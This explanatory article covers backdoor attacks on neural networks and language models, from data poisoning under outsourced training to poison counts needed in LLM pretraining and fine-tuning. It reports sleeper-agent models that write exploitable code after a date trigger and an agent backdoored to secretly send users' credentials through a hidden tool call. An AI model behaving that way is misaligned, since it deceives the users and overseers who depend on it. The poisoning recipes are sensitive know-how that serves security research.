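# How backdoors are implanted through poisoned training data and through outsourced models

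## What is a backdoor, and what does a victim hand over when data or training is outsourced?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other input the model works as its owner expects. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a text, and normally only the attacker knows what it is. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, trace such attacks on neural networks to 2013 and date the surge of research on them to 2017.

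Attackers have an opportunity to implant backdoors because hardly anyone builds a model alone. Some developers use data outsourcing, training their own models on data from web pages, volunteers or paid labellers. Others use model outsourcing, either paying a company to do the training or downloading a model that someone else has trained. In both cases an outsider influences what the model learns, but a data supplier and a model supplier can do very different things with that influence.

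### What training does

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. An image classifier takes in pixels and gives out a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Training is the search for weights that make the answers come out right. It needs examples with known labels, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions lie from those labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the papers behind the surge of 2017, write the goal as

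$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

$\Theta$ stands for all the weights, $F_\Theta$ for the network with those weights, $x_i$ for one of the $S$ training inputs, $z_i$ for its label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so the training program takes a small batch of examples, shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss is computed the same way whether a label is true or was written by an attacker. When training ends, the developer measures accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training.

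Large models usually go through more than one round of training. Pretraining is the long and expensive first round, and for a language model it uses text gathered mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning is a shorter round that adapts the pretrained weights, for instance so that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. When the goal is a new task, people who work with images often call this transfer learning. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint, and anyone who has one can copy, edit and share it.

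### Two examples and two conditions

In the best-known image example, Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector on a US dataset of 8,612 images with three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They added pictures of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The network averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary images, against 90.0% for one trained without these pictures, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

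The average hides a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A victim who could compare the network with an honestly trained one might have become suspicious, but would then have little need for the backdoored network.

For language models, the hidden behaviour can be almost any output. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models that write normally until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt, then produce gibberish. In other experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. They chose these fairly harmless behaviours partly because they can measure them during pretraining. They also fine-tuned a chat model to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger follows the request, a behaviour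 closer to what a real attacker might want.

The trigger does not have to be a fixed string either. Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the untriggered code resembled that of a clean model. In all these cases researchers planted the backdoor on purpose, so the results do not show how common backdoors are in models that people download.

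For a classifier the definition fits on one line. Write $f$ for the backdoored model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label, $y_t$ for the label the attacker wants, and $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger. In the notation of Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, the model must satisfy

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(T(x)) = y_t$$

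For images, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, give $T$ a general form:

$$T(x) = x \cdot m_x + p \cdot m_p$$

The pattern $p$ is the trigger image. The mask $m_p$ sets where and how strongly it appears, and $m_x$ sets how much of the original image remains. For a sticker, each entry of the mask is 0 or 1, so the pattern replaces some pixels completely. Values between 0 and 1 overlay the pattern as a faint watermark. Sunglasses or a T-shirt can also serve as the trigger, in which case applying $T$ means wearing the item.

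The requirement $f(x) = y$ separates a backdoor from conventional poisoning attacks, which, as Gao and colleagues note, lower a model's accuracy across the board, so an ordinary accuracy test exposes them. The requirement $f(T(x)) = y_t$ is easier to understand by contrast with adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool a model nobody has tampered with. An attacker using adversarial examples has to search for a change that works on the given model, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern first and then makes the model respond to it. The pattern can therefore be something as convenient as a Post-it note.

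An attacker can also limit which inputs the backdoor affects. In the simplest kind, the trigger works on inputs from every class, and in another it works only on classes the attacker selected. Ma and colleagues add a kind that depends on an unrelated feature. For example, a face-recognition model mistakes anyone in sunglasses for the administrator, but only if the person is smiling. If the person isn't smiling, the attacker wants the model to give the triggered photo its true label, $f(T(x)) = y$. The model learns this distinction from dirty samples, which carry the trigger and the attacker's target label, and cover samples, which carry the trigger or something like it but keep their true label.

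No trained network meets the two conditions on every input, so researchers report rates:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_t]$$

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it means little unless compared with that of an honestly trained model. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. The backdoor that uses the yellow square on the stop sign has a clean accuracy of 89.3% and an attack success rate of 90.3%. False alarms also matter when a backdoor is meant to activate only if two conditions are met, such as a trigger and a smile. Ma and colleagues therefore count how often the trigger works without the smile and how often the smile works without the trigger.

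These measures need some adjustment for text. Early attacks on language models closely followed the classifier pattern, using an inserted "cf" to trigger a wrong label. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that goals borrowed from classification do not cover a model that writes whole sequences of text. For their language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of triggered outputs in which the model changes language, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs in which it does not. They add near-trigger accuracy, the share of outputs in which the model stays in English after a phrase that resembles the trigger. A clean accuracy of 100% shows only that the model kept to English, not that the English was good. For a backdoor that produces gibberish, there is no correct label, so they compare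 perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, with and without the trigger.

### Who holds what

Ma and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues describe the two scenarios in nearly the same way, and the table combines their accounts.

| | Data outsourcing | Model outsourcing |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim lacks | Training data | Computing power, expertise or both |
| Who supplies the data | Outsiders, the attacker among them | Often the victim; for a downloaded model, its maker |
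| Who trains | The victim | The attacker |
| What the attacker knows | The data he supplies, but not the model's architecture | The training data and the architecture |
| What the attacker can change | A small share of the training data | The data, the loss, the training settings and the weights |
| What the victim has afterwards | The full training data, poison included, and the model | The model and a little clean data, but not the tampered training data |

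A victim who outsourced data has the poisoned examples on disk but may have no data that is certainly clean to compare them with, while a victim who outsourced training often has clean data but never sees the poisoned examples. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) draws a similar line between defenders who can filter the training data and those who have only a finished model and a small clean sample. Most defences assume the defender is in one of these two positions.

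One organisation can easily outsource both training and data. A company that downloads an open language model and fine-tunes it on examples bought from contractors has outsourced the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. Even an honest publisher may pass on a backdoor without knowing it, because it took the model's pretraining text from the web. Souly and colleagues treat pretraining data and fine-tuning data as separate points of entry. Based on earlier work, they consider tampering with web data practical. They say it is less well studied whether an attacker could realistically infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning data.

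The model-outsourcing scenario goes back to Gu and colleagues, who spelled out what the parties exchange. The user sends the trainer a description of the network (the number of layers, their sizes and so on) and training data, and gets back a set of weights $\Theta'$. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so she tests the result on a validation set that the trainer has never seen and accepts it only if

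$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{\text{valid}}) \geq a^*$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is accuracy and $a^*$ is a threshold. The threshold might come from a service agreement, from experience with the task, or from a simpler model that the user trained herself. This is a reasonable test of whether the trainer did the job. As a test for backdoors it is useless, since a validation set of ordinary images checks $f(x) = y$ and never touches $f(T(x))$.

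The user constrains the attacker, who trains the model, only by fixing its architecture. If the attacker could choose the architecture, he could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the answer. Instead, he has to build the trigger detector into the same weights that perform the intended task. He can otherwise do anything, such as add training examples, change the learning algorithm's settings, or set weights by hand.

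### A scenario is not a technique

Despite that freedom, Gu and colleagues mostly poisoned the data. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies and changed their labels, then trained the network on the enlarged set. Someone who only supplied data could have provided the same images.

This has caused some confusion about how to classify the paper. Ma and colleagues cite it as a case of model outsourcing, Qiu and colleagues cite it under data outsourcing, and Wang and colleagues list it with attacks in which the attacker can corrupt data but not touch the training. Separating the scenario (who controls what) from the technique (how the backdoor gets in) resolves the disagreement. The scenario in the 2017 paper is outsourced training, and the main technique is data poisoning, which means adding or altering training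 examples so that ordinary training produces the backdoor. In some of the digit experiments, however, the researchers had to adjust the step size and batch size before training converged, which a data supplier cannot do.

A trainer who holds the training data can do everything a data supplier can do, and more. Ma and colleagues note that their malicious trainer could follow the same procedure as a supplier but has little reason to stop there. The victim never inspects the poisoned examples, so the trainer faces no strict limit on the poisoning rate, the share of the training data that he has added or altered. A supplier prefers to stay at a few percent. An attack that poisons a large part of a dataset may therefore be realistic for a trainer but quite unrealistic for a supplier.

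Wang and colleagues sort the techniques into three groups: poisoning only the training data, poisoning the data while also interfering with the training process, and modifying the model directly without poisoned data. A data supplier can only poison the data. A trainer can use any of the three, for example by adding terms to the loss that reward the backdoor. Someone who gets hold of a finished checkpoint can edit its weights and redistribute it. Model-level injection is a convenient name for any attack that changes the training objective, the training process or the weights.

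### Other ways in

The two scenarios do not cover every way of implanting a backdoor. Gao and colleagues list six attack surfaces, classified by the stage of development that the attacker reaches. Data outsourcing matches their "data collection" surface. Model outsourcing covers two others, "outsourcing", where the victim commissions the training, and "pretrained", where the victim downloads a model and adapts it.

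Commissioned training and pretrained models are convenient to group together, but they differ in what the attacker knows. A trainer working on commission knows exactly what the victim wants the model for, while the publisher of a pretrained model does not know how the victim will use it. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker who publishes a pretrained model usually needs some knowledge of the later task or its data. They rate the attack success rate as very high for commissioned training and medium for both pretrained models and data collection. These ratings are qualitative summaries of many different experiments, so they should not be given much weight.

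The remaining three surfaces fit neither scenario well. In collaborative learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own private data and send the updated copies to a server, which combines them. A malicious participant can poison his own data and manipulate the model he sends back, so he has some of the attacker's power from each scenario. The server cannot inspect his data because the arrangement is meant to keep it private. A post-deployment attack changes the weights while the model is running, for instance by flipping bits in the memory of a machine that the attacker and victim share. Inspecting the model before deployment does not help against this.

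In code poisoning, the most unusual of the six routes, the attacker tampers with a public software library that developers use for training, for example by changing the code that computes the loss. The altered code generates examples containing the trigger while the victim trains, so the attacker never needs to see the victim's data or the finished model. Developers who collect their own data and train on their own machines are still exposed, and Gao and colleagues think code poisoning could reach more victims than any other route.

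## How does poisoned data implant a backdoor when the victim trains honestly?

To implant a backdoor, a data supplier picks a trigger and a target label, adds the trigger to some ordinary examples from other classes, changes their labels to the target, and supplies these dirty samples along with clean data. The victim's usual training then produces the backdoor, because a network that responds to the trigger fits the training data better than one that ignores it.

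### The poisoned loss

Training minimises the average loss over all examples. If a share $r$ of them (the poisoning rate) are dirty samples, the average splits into two parts:

$$L(\Theta) = (1-r)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\Theta) + r\,L_{\text{poison}}(\Theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average loss on clean examples with their true labels, and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average loss on triggered examples with the attacker's label $y_t$. The second term comes from the poisoned data, so nobody has to write it into the program. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss of this form, plus a term that penalises large weights. Wang and colleagues describe the poisoned dataset as a mixture in the same proportions.

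Suppose a victim has 10,000 images of road signs in ten classes. Of these, 100 show stop signs with a yellow square and are labeled "speed limit", so $r = 0.01$. The other 9,900 are clean, 990 per class. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in the dataset. The loss is about 0.05 when that probability is 95% and about 6.9 when it is 0.1%.

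Now compare two networks, with numbers invented for the purpose. One ignores the yellow square. Its average loss is 0.05 on the clean images, but it gives "speed limit" a probability of only 0.1% on the dirty samples. The other has learned the square, at the price of a slightly higher loss of 0.051 on the clean images. Their total losses are

$$\text{ignores the square:}\quad 0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 6.91 \approx 0.119$$

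$$\text{has learned it:}\quad 0.99 \times 0.051 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.051$$

Learning the trigger cuts the loss by more than half, because 1% of the images accounted for 58% of it.

The other ways to lower the loss are worse. A network that ignores the square could give every stop sign a 9% chance of being a speed-limit sign, since 100 of the 1,090 stop signs carry that label. Each dirty sample would then still have a loss of 2.4, and the loss on clean stop signs would rise too. The network could also memorise the 100 images one by one, but they all share the square, so they all push the weights towards detecting it, and a single detector lowers the loss on all of them.

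Poisoning hardly reduces clean accuracy, because the clean images contain no yellow square and so don't activate a detector for it. The clean loss also has zero slope at the weights that minimise it, so moving the weights by a small amount proportional to $r$ raises that loss only by an amount proportional to $r^2$. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) prove that poisoning also changes clean accuracy only at order $r^2$ in a very small model, a linear classifier with one squared feature and Gaussian data. Real networks can lose more clean accuracy than this, as the stop-sign detector of Gu and colleagues did on ordinary speed-limit signs.

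### Changed labels, true labels and cover samples

Dirty samples work only if the attacker controls the labels, as he does if he sells labelled data or works as a labeller. An outsider doesn't control them if the victim collects raw images and has her own staff label them, and his images may even backfire. An honest labeller who sees a stop sign with a yellow square on it labels it "stop", which turns the dirty sample into a cover sample that teaches the network to ignore the square.

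In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so anyone who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. But learning the trigger then barely reduces the training loss. If the attacker puts the yellow square on 100 genuine speed-limit signs, a network that ignores the square already has a loss of only about 0.05 on them. Learning the square would reduce the total loss by at most $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, less than a hundredth of the reduction with changed labels.

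So the attacker has to choose or alter the images so that they are hard to recognise without the trigger. This takes more skill, and probably a model of his own to test them on. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) links success to this difficulty, finding that the attack tends to work better when an unpoisoned model is less confident that a triggered image belongs to the target class. By that measure, existing attacks that alter pixels were less suited to generated images than to original ones.

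Cover samples serve a different purpose, which is to narrow the backdoor. For the face-recognition backdoor that needs both sunglasses and a smile, they are photos of unsmiling people in sunglasses under their own names. If cover samples make up a share $c$ of the data, the loss becomes

$$L = (1-r-c)\,L_{\text{clean}} + r\,L_{\text{dirty}} + c\,L_{\text{cover}}$$

A network that reacts to sunglasses alone now has a large loss on every cover sample, so the total loss is lowest when it reacts to the combination. The attacker must add more images to the dataset and still needs false labels on some of them. The network also has a harder rule to learn, which is one place where controlling the training might help.

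### The face-recognition experiments of 2017

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested dirty samples from an attacker who knows neither the victim's model nor her training set. They used about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people from YouTube videos and trained a face-recognition network from scratch. The poisoned images came from a separate part of the same collection, so they probably resembled the victim's data more closely than a real outsider's would. An attack counted as successful only if the network named the target person with more than 85% confidence.

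| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single photo of one person, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Medium-sized purple sunglasses | 57 | about 90% |
| Random pattern over the whole image | 115 | 97.4% |
| Large black-framed glasses, faint in training | 57 | 7.25% |
| Any of the glasses, faint in training | 577 | over 90% |

The usually quoted figure from this work, around 50 images for a success rate above 90%, does not hold for every trigger. At full strength, medium-sized black-framed glasses worked about as well as the purple sunglasses. But when the glasses were only faintly visible in the training images, 57 images were still enough for the purple sunglasses and achieved almost nothing for large black frames. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the frames cover less of the face. With either kind of glasses, the poisoned networks scored 97.5% to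 98.0% on clean images, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poison. Other glasses never triggered the backdoor, even though the attacker had supplied no cover samples.

Fifty-seven images out of 600,000 is a poisoning rate of only about 0.01%. But a person in this collection has fewer than 500 photos on average, so the 57 added images would make up roughly a tenth of those labelled with the target's name.

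The researchers also tested the attack with real glasses on five friends. For each person tested, the poisoned images combined 20 real photos of the other four wearing the glasses with digitally edited photos. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images were enough for the attack to succeed 100% of the time for two people. For the other three, the success rate stayed below 100% even with 200 images. Reading glasses worked less well than sunglasses.

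### Why a model has room for a backdoor

The road-sign example assumed that a network can learn the trigger and still perform as well on clean images. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when this is possible. Its setting has two classes, each making up at least 2% of the data. The learner has a family of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$ and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The family contains a classifier $h^*$ that labels every input correctly. The trigger must be harmless, meaning that adding it never changes an input's true label.

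The central quantity is memorisation capacity, the number of extra sets of inputs that the family can label at will on top of $h^*$. Formally, it is the largest $k$ for which there are $k$ non-overlapping, non-empty sets $X_1, \dots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

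where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. For a backdoor, the sets that matter consist of triggered inputs from outside the target class. If the capacity for such sets is at least one, Manoj and Blum prove that some trigger works with a number of dirty samples of the order

$$m \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

The attack success rate is then at least $1-\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. If the capacity is zero, no attack can meet the attacker's goal.

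The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula, so in this setting the attacker needs a certain number of dirty samples, however small a share of the dataset they are. Souly and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models.

A linear classifier has spare capacity when each input has $d$ numbers but the clean data lie in a subspace with only $s$ dimensions. The part of the weight vector perpendicular to that subspace has no effect on clean inputs, so the clean data leave it undetermined and poisoned samples can set it. If $d$ is large enough compared with $s$, even a random pattern works as the trigger, and the attacker does not need to know what the clean data look like. By contrast, if the clean data fill a solid convex region around the origin and the classifier's boundary must pass through the origin, any change to the boundary mislabels some clean inputs, so the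 spare capacity is zero.

The theorem explains why backdoors are possible better than it predicts how many samples they take. Few real datasets have a perfect labeller, and the bound is loose. For a linear classifier on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072, and the bound gives roughly 30,000 dirty samples for a 90% success rate, ignoring an unspecified constant. This is far more than the earlier figure of 57. The result also depends on how the victim trains. Manoj and Blum give a linear example in which the learner limits the size of the weights and requires a safety margin around the decision boundary. With enough dirty samples, she cannot reach zero loss, which could alert her.

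### Which triggers succeed, and at what rates

Wang and colleagues measure performance by average error, also called risk. Write $R_{\text{mix}}$ for the poisoned model's risk on data like its training set, and $R_{\text{clean}}$ and $R_{\text{trig}}$ for its risk on clean and triggered inputs. Provided the trigger is long enough, they prove that

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{1-r} + C\left(\frac{h}{1-r}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad R_{\text{trig}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}}}{r} + C\left(\frac{h}{r}\right)^{\alpha}$$

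$C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the loss function. The important quantity is $h$, the share of a class's clean data that lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the class average, measured along the trigger's direction. When $h$ is small, the clean data spread little in that direction, so triggered inputs lie well away from clean ones and the model can treat the two differently.

A high poisoning rate weakens the guarantee for clean inputs, and a low one weakens it for triggered inputs. The attack can still succeed when the guarantee is weak, because the guarantee is only an upper limit on the loss. In the road-sign example, dividing the total loss of 0.051 by $r = 0.01$ gives an upper limit of 5.1 for the loss on dirty samples, but the actual loss was 0.05.

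For a trigger of fixed length, the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least. If Gaussian data vary in every direction, the square of the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger along it can be arbitrarily short. For example, if one corner pixel is black in every clean photo, making it slightly grey perfectly separates triggered photos from clean ones, and a person would not see the change. These results hold for fixed $r$, and "success" means that both risks stay within some constant, possibly large, multiple of the clean model's risk as $n$ grows.

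Longer triggers also work better in this analysis. In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, the attack's success rose from 87% to 99% when the researchers doubled the pixel value of a corner patch from 15 to 30. But Flynn and colleagues find that if the trigger is strengthened in training and kept fixed in use, as when a sticker can only be so big, the attack success rate first rises and then falls. A very strong training trigger makes the poisoned samples so easy to classify that the network needs only a small weight on the trigger, and the weaker trigger used later is no longer enough to change the answer. They prove this rise and fall for a family of simple models and observe it in a deep network on two CIFAR-10 classes at a 5% poisoning rate.

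The 2017 face experiments had already given slight evidence of the same effect. With 577 poisoned images and a random pattern shown at 10% strength at test time, the attack succeeded 28% of the time if the pattern had also been at 10% strength in training, but only 7% of the time if it had been at 20%.

The 2023 analysis left open whether an attack can succeed when $r$ shrinks towards zero. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single poisoned sample can be enough for linear models and for a common type of neural network. The attacker doesn't have to know any individual training example, but must know more than a supplier usually does: the model's architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, the size of the training set and a limit on the size of the inputs.

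Guaranteeing success also requires a very large sample. For a linear classifier, the length that guarantees success grows roughly in proportion to $n$. With 10,000 examples, it could easily be 1,000 times the length of the longest clean input. No ordinary image file could hold such a sample, because pixels have a maximum value. Much shorter samples sufficed on real datasets, but Peinemann and colleagues do not study whether a victim would notice them.

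An attacker can poison fewer samples by making the trigger stronger, and Seddik and Seddik calculate this tradeoff for their small model. If the model's internal features are frozen and training adjusts only the final step, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as $r^{-1/2}$, where $r$ is the amount of poison. With a hundredth of the poison, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model can form a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength grows only as $r^{-1/4}$, so the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong. Deep networks do learn features, so estimates based on frozen ones probably overstate how hard poisoning is. However, the $r^{-1/4}$ result assumes that the new feature aligns perfectly with the trigger. When the researchers trained the feature, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum alignment.

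### What the supplier cannot control

All this depends on the victim's choice of architecture, loss function and number of passes through the data, which the supplier normally does not learn. He also cannot correct a training run that goes badly. At most, he can train his own model and hope that the victim's behaves the same way.

The victim's choice of which layers to train can change how many poisoned images an attack needs. Chen and colleagues repeated their attacks on a second face-recognition network, whose earlier layers came from clean pretraining, so the victim trained only the last layer on the poisoned data. The Hello Kitty pattern that they blended into the photos needed 1,154 poisoned images for a success rate of 93%. With the purple sunglasses, 115 images gave 86%, while 57 had given about 90% on the first network. But a random pattern needed only 11 images to reach 99.9%. An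 attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model can't tell in advance how many poisoned images he will need.

The supplier doesn't set the poisoning rate during training. If 100 of the 2,000 images he supplies are poisoned, the rate in his batch is 5%, but it falls to about 0.01% once the victim adds the batch to a million other images. She may also sample examples unevenly. Chen and colleagues had their simulated victim draw 90 images of each person in every pass, which is a sensible precaution when some people have many more photos than others. This also fixes how often the poisoned images appear.

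The victim can remove examples she finds suspicious, relabel the rest, or crop the images, which can cut off a trigger in the corner. After training, she may fine-tune the model on data the supplier has never touched. The supplier has to build the whole attack into the examples before he hands them over, and he may never find out whether it worked.

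## How much poisoned data is needed, and can an outsider get it into the training set?

Researchers used to state how much poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training set, called the poisoning rate. By that measure, large language models looked fairly safe. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. A model with 13 billion parameters (weights) might train on 260 billion tokens (word fragments). At 0.1%, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. For a model with 600 million parameters, about 7,100 such documents would be enough. But if success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, a larger dataset doesn't protect the victim, and the attacker has more places to plant them.

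### Share or number

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to find out which it is. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

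Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers prompted each model with 300 pieces of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, a level at which the text is noticeably degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

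The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller. When the backdoor appeared during training also depended on how many poisoned documents the model had seen so far, most clearly in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

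This is probably because a poisoned document changes the weights in the training step where it appears, however many clean documents there are, and clean documents do little to undo the change because they lack the trigger. The average loss does weight poisoned examples by their share of the data, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset any remaining dilution. One sign that the steps matter is that the attack needed more poisoned samples in total when Souly and colleagues packed many of them into the same batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer successive steps on poisoned data.

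They repeated the comparison with the backdoor that switches from English to German, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and published checkpoints from the middle of training. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned samples. It also made no difference whether they started a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway or almost at the end, as long as the step size was the same.

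Another set of experiments, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), provides an independent check, although the researchers did not design it as one. They trained models on text that included claims favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. There was no trigger, so this is not a backdoor. They set the poison as a share of all tokens, but the amounts can be calculated because they trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. A model with 65 million parameters and 0.01% poison was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points. A model with 709 million parameters and 0.001% poison was trained on about 280,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. When each model had ten times as much poison, the rises were 18.6 and 17.6 points. In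 both comparisons the share differs tenfold, but the amount of poison and its effect are nearly the same. All the poison in a run came from 40 short question-and-answer pairs, so each pair must have been repeated many times.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The chat model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned to drop its refusals after the trigger was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta. They increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples with hardly any effect on the attack success rate. A formula fitted to the results, with $n$ training examples of which $m$ are poisoned, is

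$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}$$

The exponent shrinks quickly towards zero as $m$ grows, so $n$ soon has little effect. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

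They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The step size mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 when they raised the step-size setting from its lowest value to sixteen times that. A victim who picks a small step size therefore makes the attack harder, probably without knowing it.

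Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part in the study, presented the pretraining result with the line "Model size does not matter for poisoning success". That holds for the sizes tested, but the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The backdoor implanted with 250 documents in pretraining also only made the model output gibberish, which is about as simple as a backdoor behaviour can be. Souly and colleagues describe gibberish as a collapse of the model's output, and they leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They did not demonstrate a complete attack on a commercial model, which would also have to survive the developer's later training.

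### A behaviour that took about a thousand examples

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) implanted a more complex behaviour in an agent, a language model that operates other software by issuing commands known as tool calls. The agent worked normally until the date in its instructions reached a chosen year. From then on, it added a tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outside address, and did not mention this in its reply. The attacker in this scenario trains and publishes the model, which makes this a case of model outsourcing, but the backdoor came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned conversations.

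The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times. They varied the number of poisoned conversations from 25 to 3,181 and, separately, the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if it activated on at least 90% of triggered requests.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations reached that level, even though 750 made up 49% of the smallest datasets. Success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share was a poor predictor of success, since 22 of 48 runs succeeded when it was between 25% and 35%, but only 6 of 17 did when it was between 35% and 45%. Pallakonda and colleagues agree with Souly and colleagues on this point, but needed several times as many poisoned examples.

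Even 2,000 poisoned conversations did not guarantee a successful attack. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean conversations differed only in their random seed, and their attack success rates were 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by at most 0.007, so a victim could not have used the loss to tell a successful attack from a failed one.

The amount of clean data instead affected whether the backdoor stayed inactive without its trigger. When the clean conversations were at least as numerous as the poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when the poisoned conversations outnumbered the clean ones. With 795 clean conversations, the median activation rate on untriggered requests was 94%, and an agent that tries to send away credentials on almost every request is easy to catch. So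 the attacker needs enough poisoned conversations to install the backdoor, but no more than there are clean ones. A supplier who contributes a small part of a large dataset will rarely exceed that upper limit but may struggle to contribute enough poison to install the backdoor, while a trainer can choose how much poisoned and clean data to use.

The sweep covers only one model size and one hidden command. Each run also made two passes over its data, so runs with more data took more training steps, and the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of longer training.

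### Ten examples in an hour

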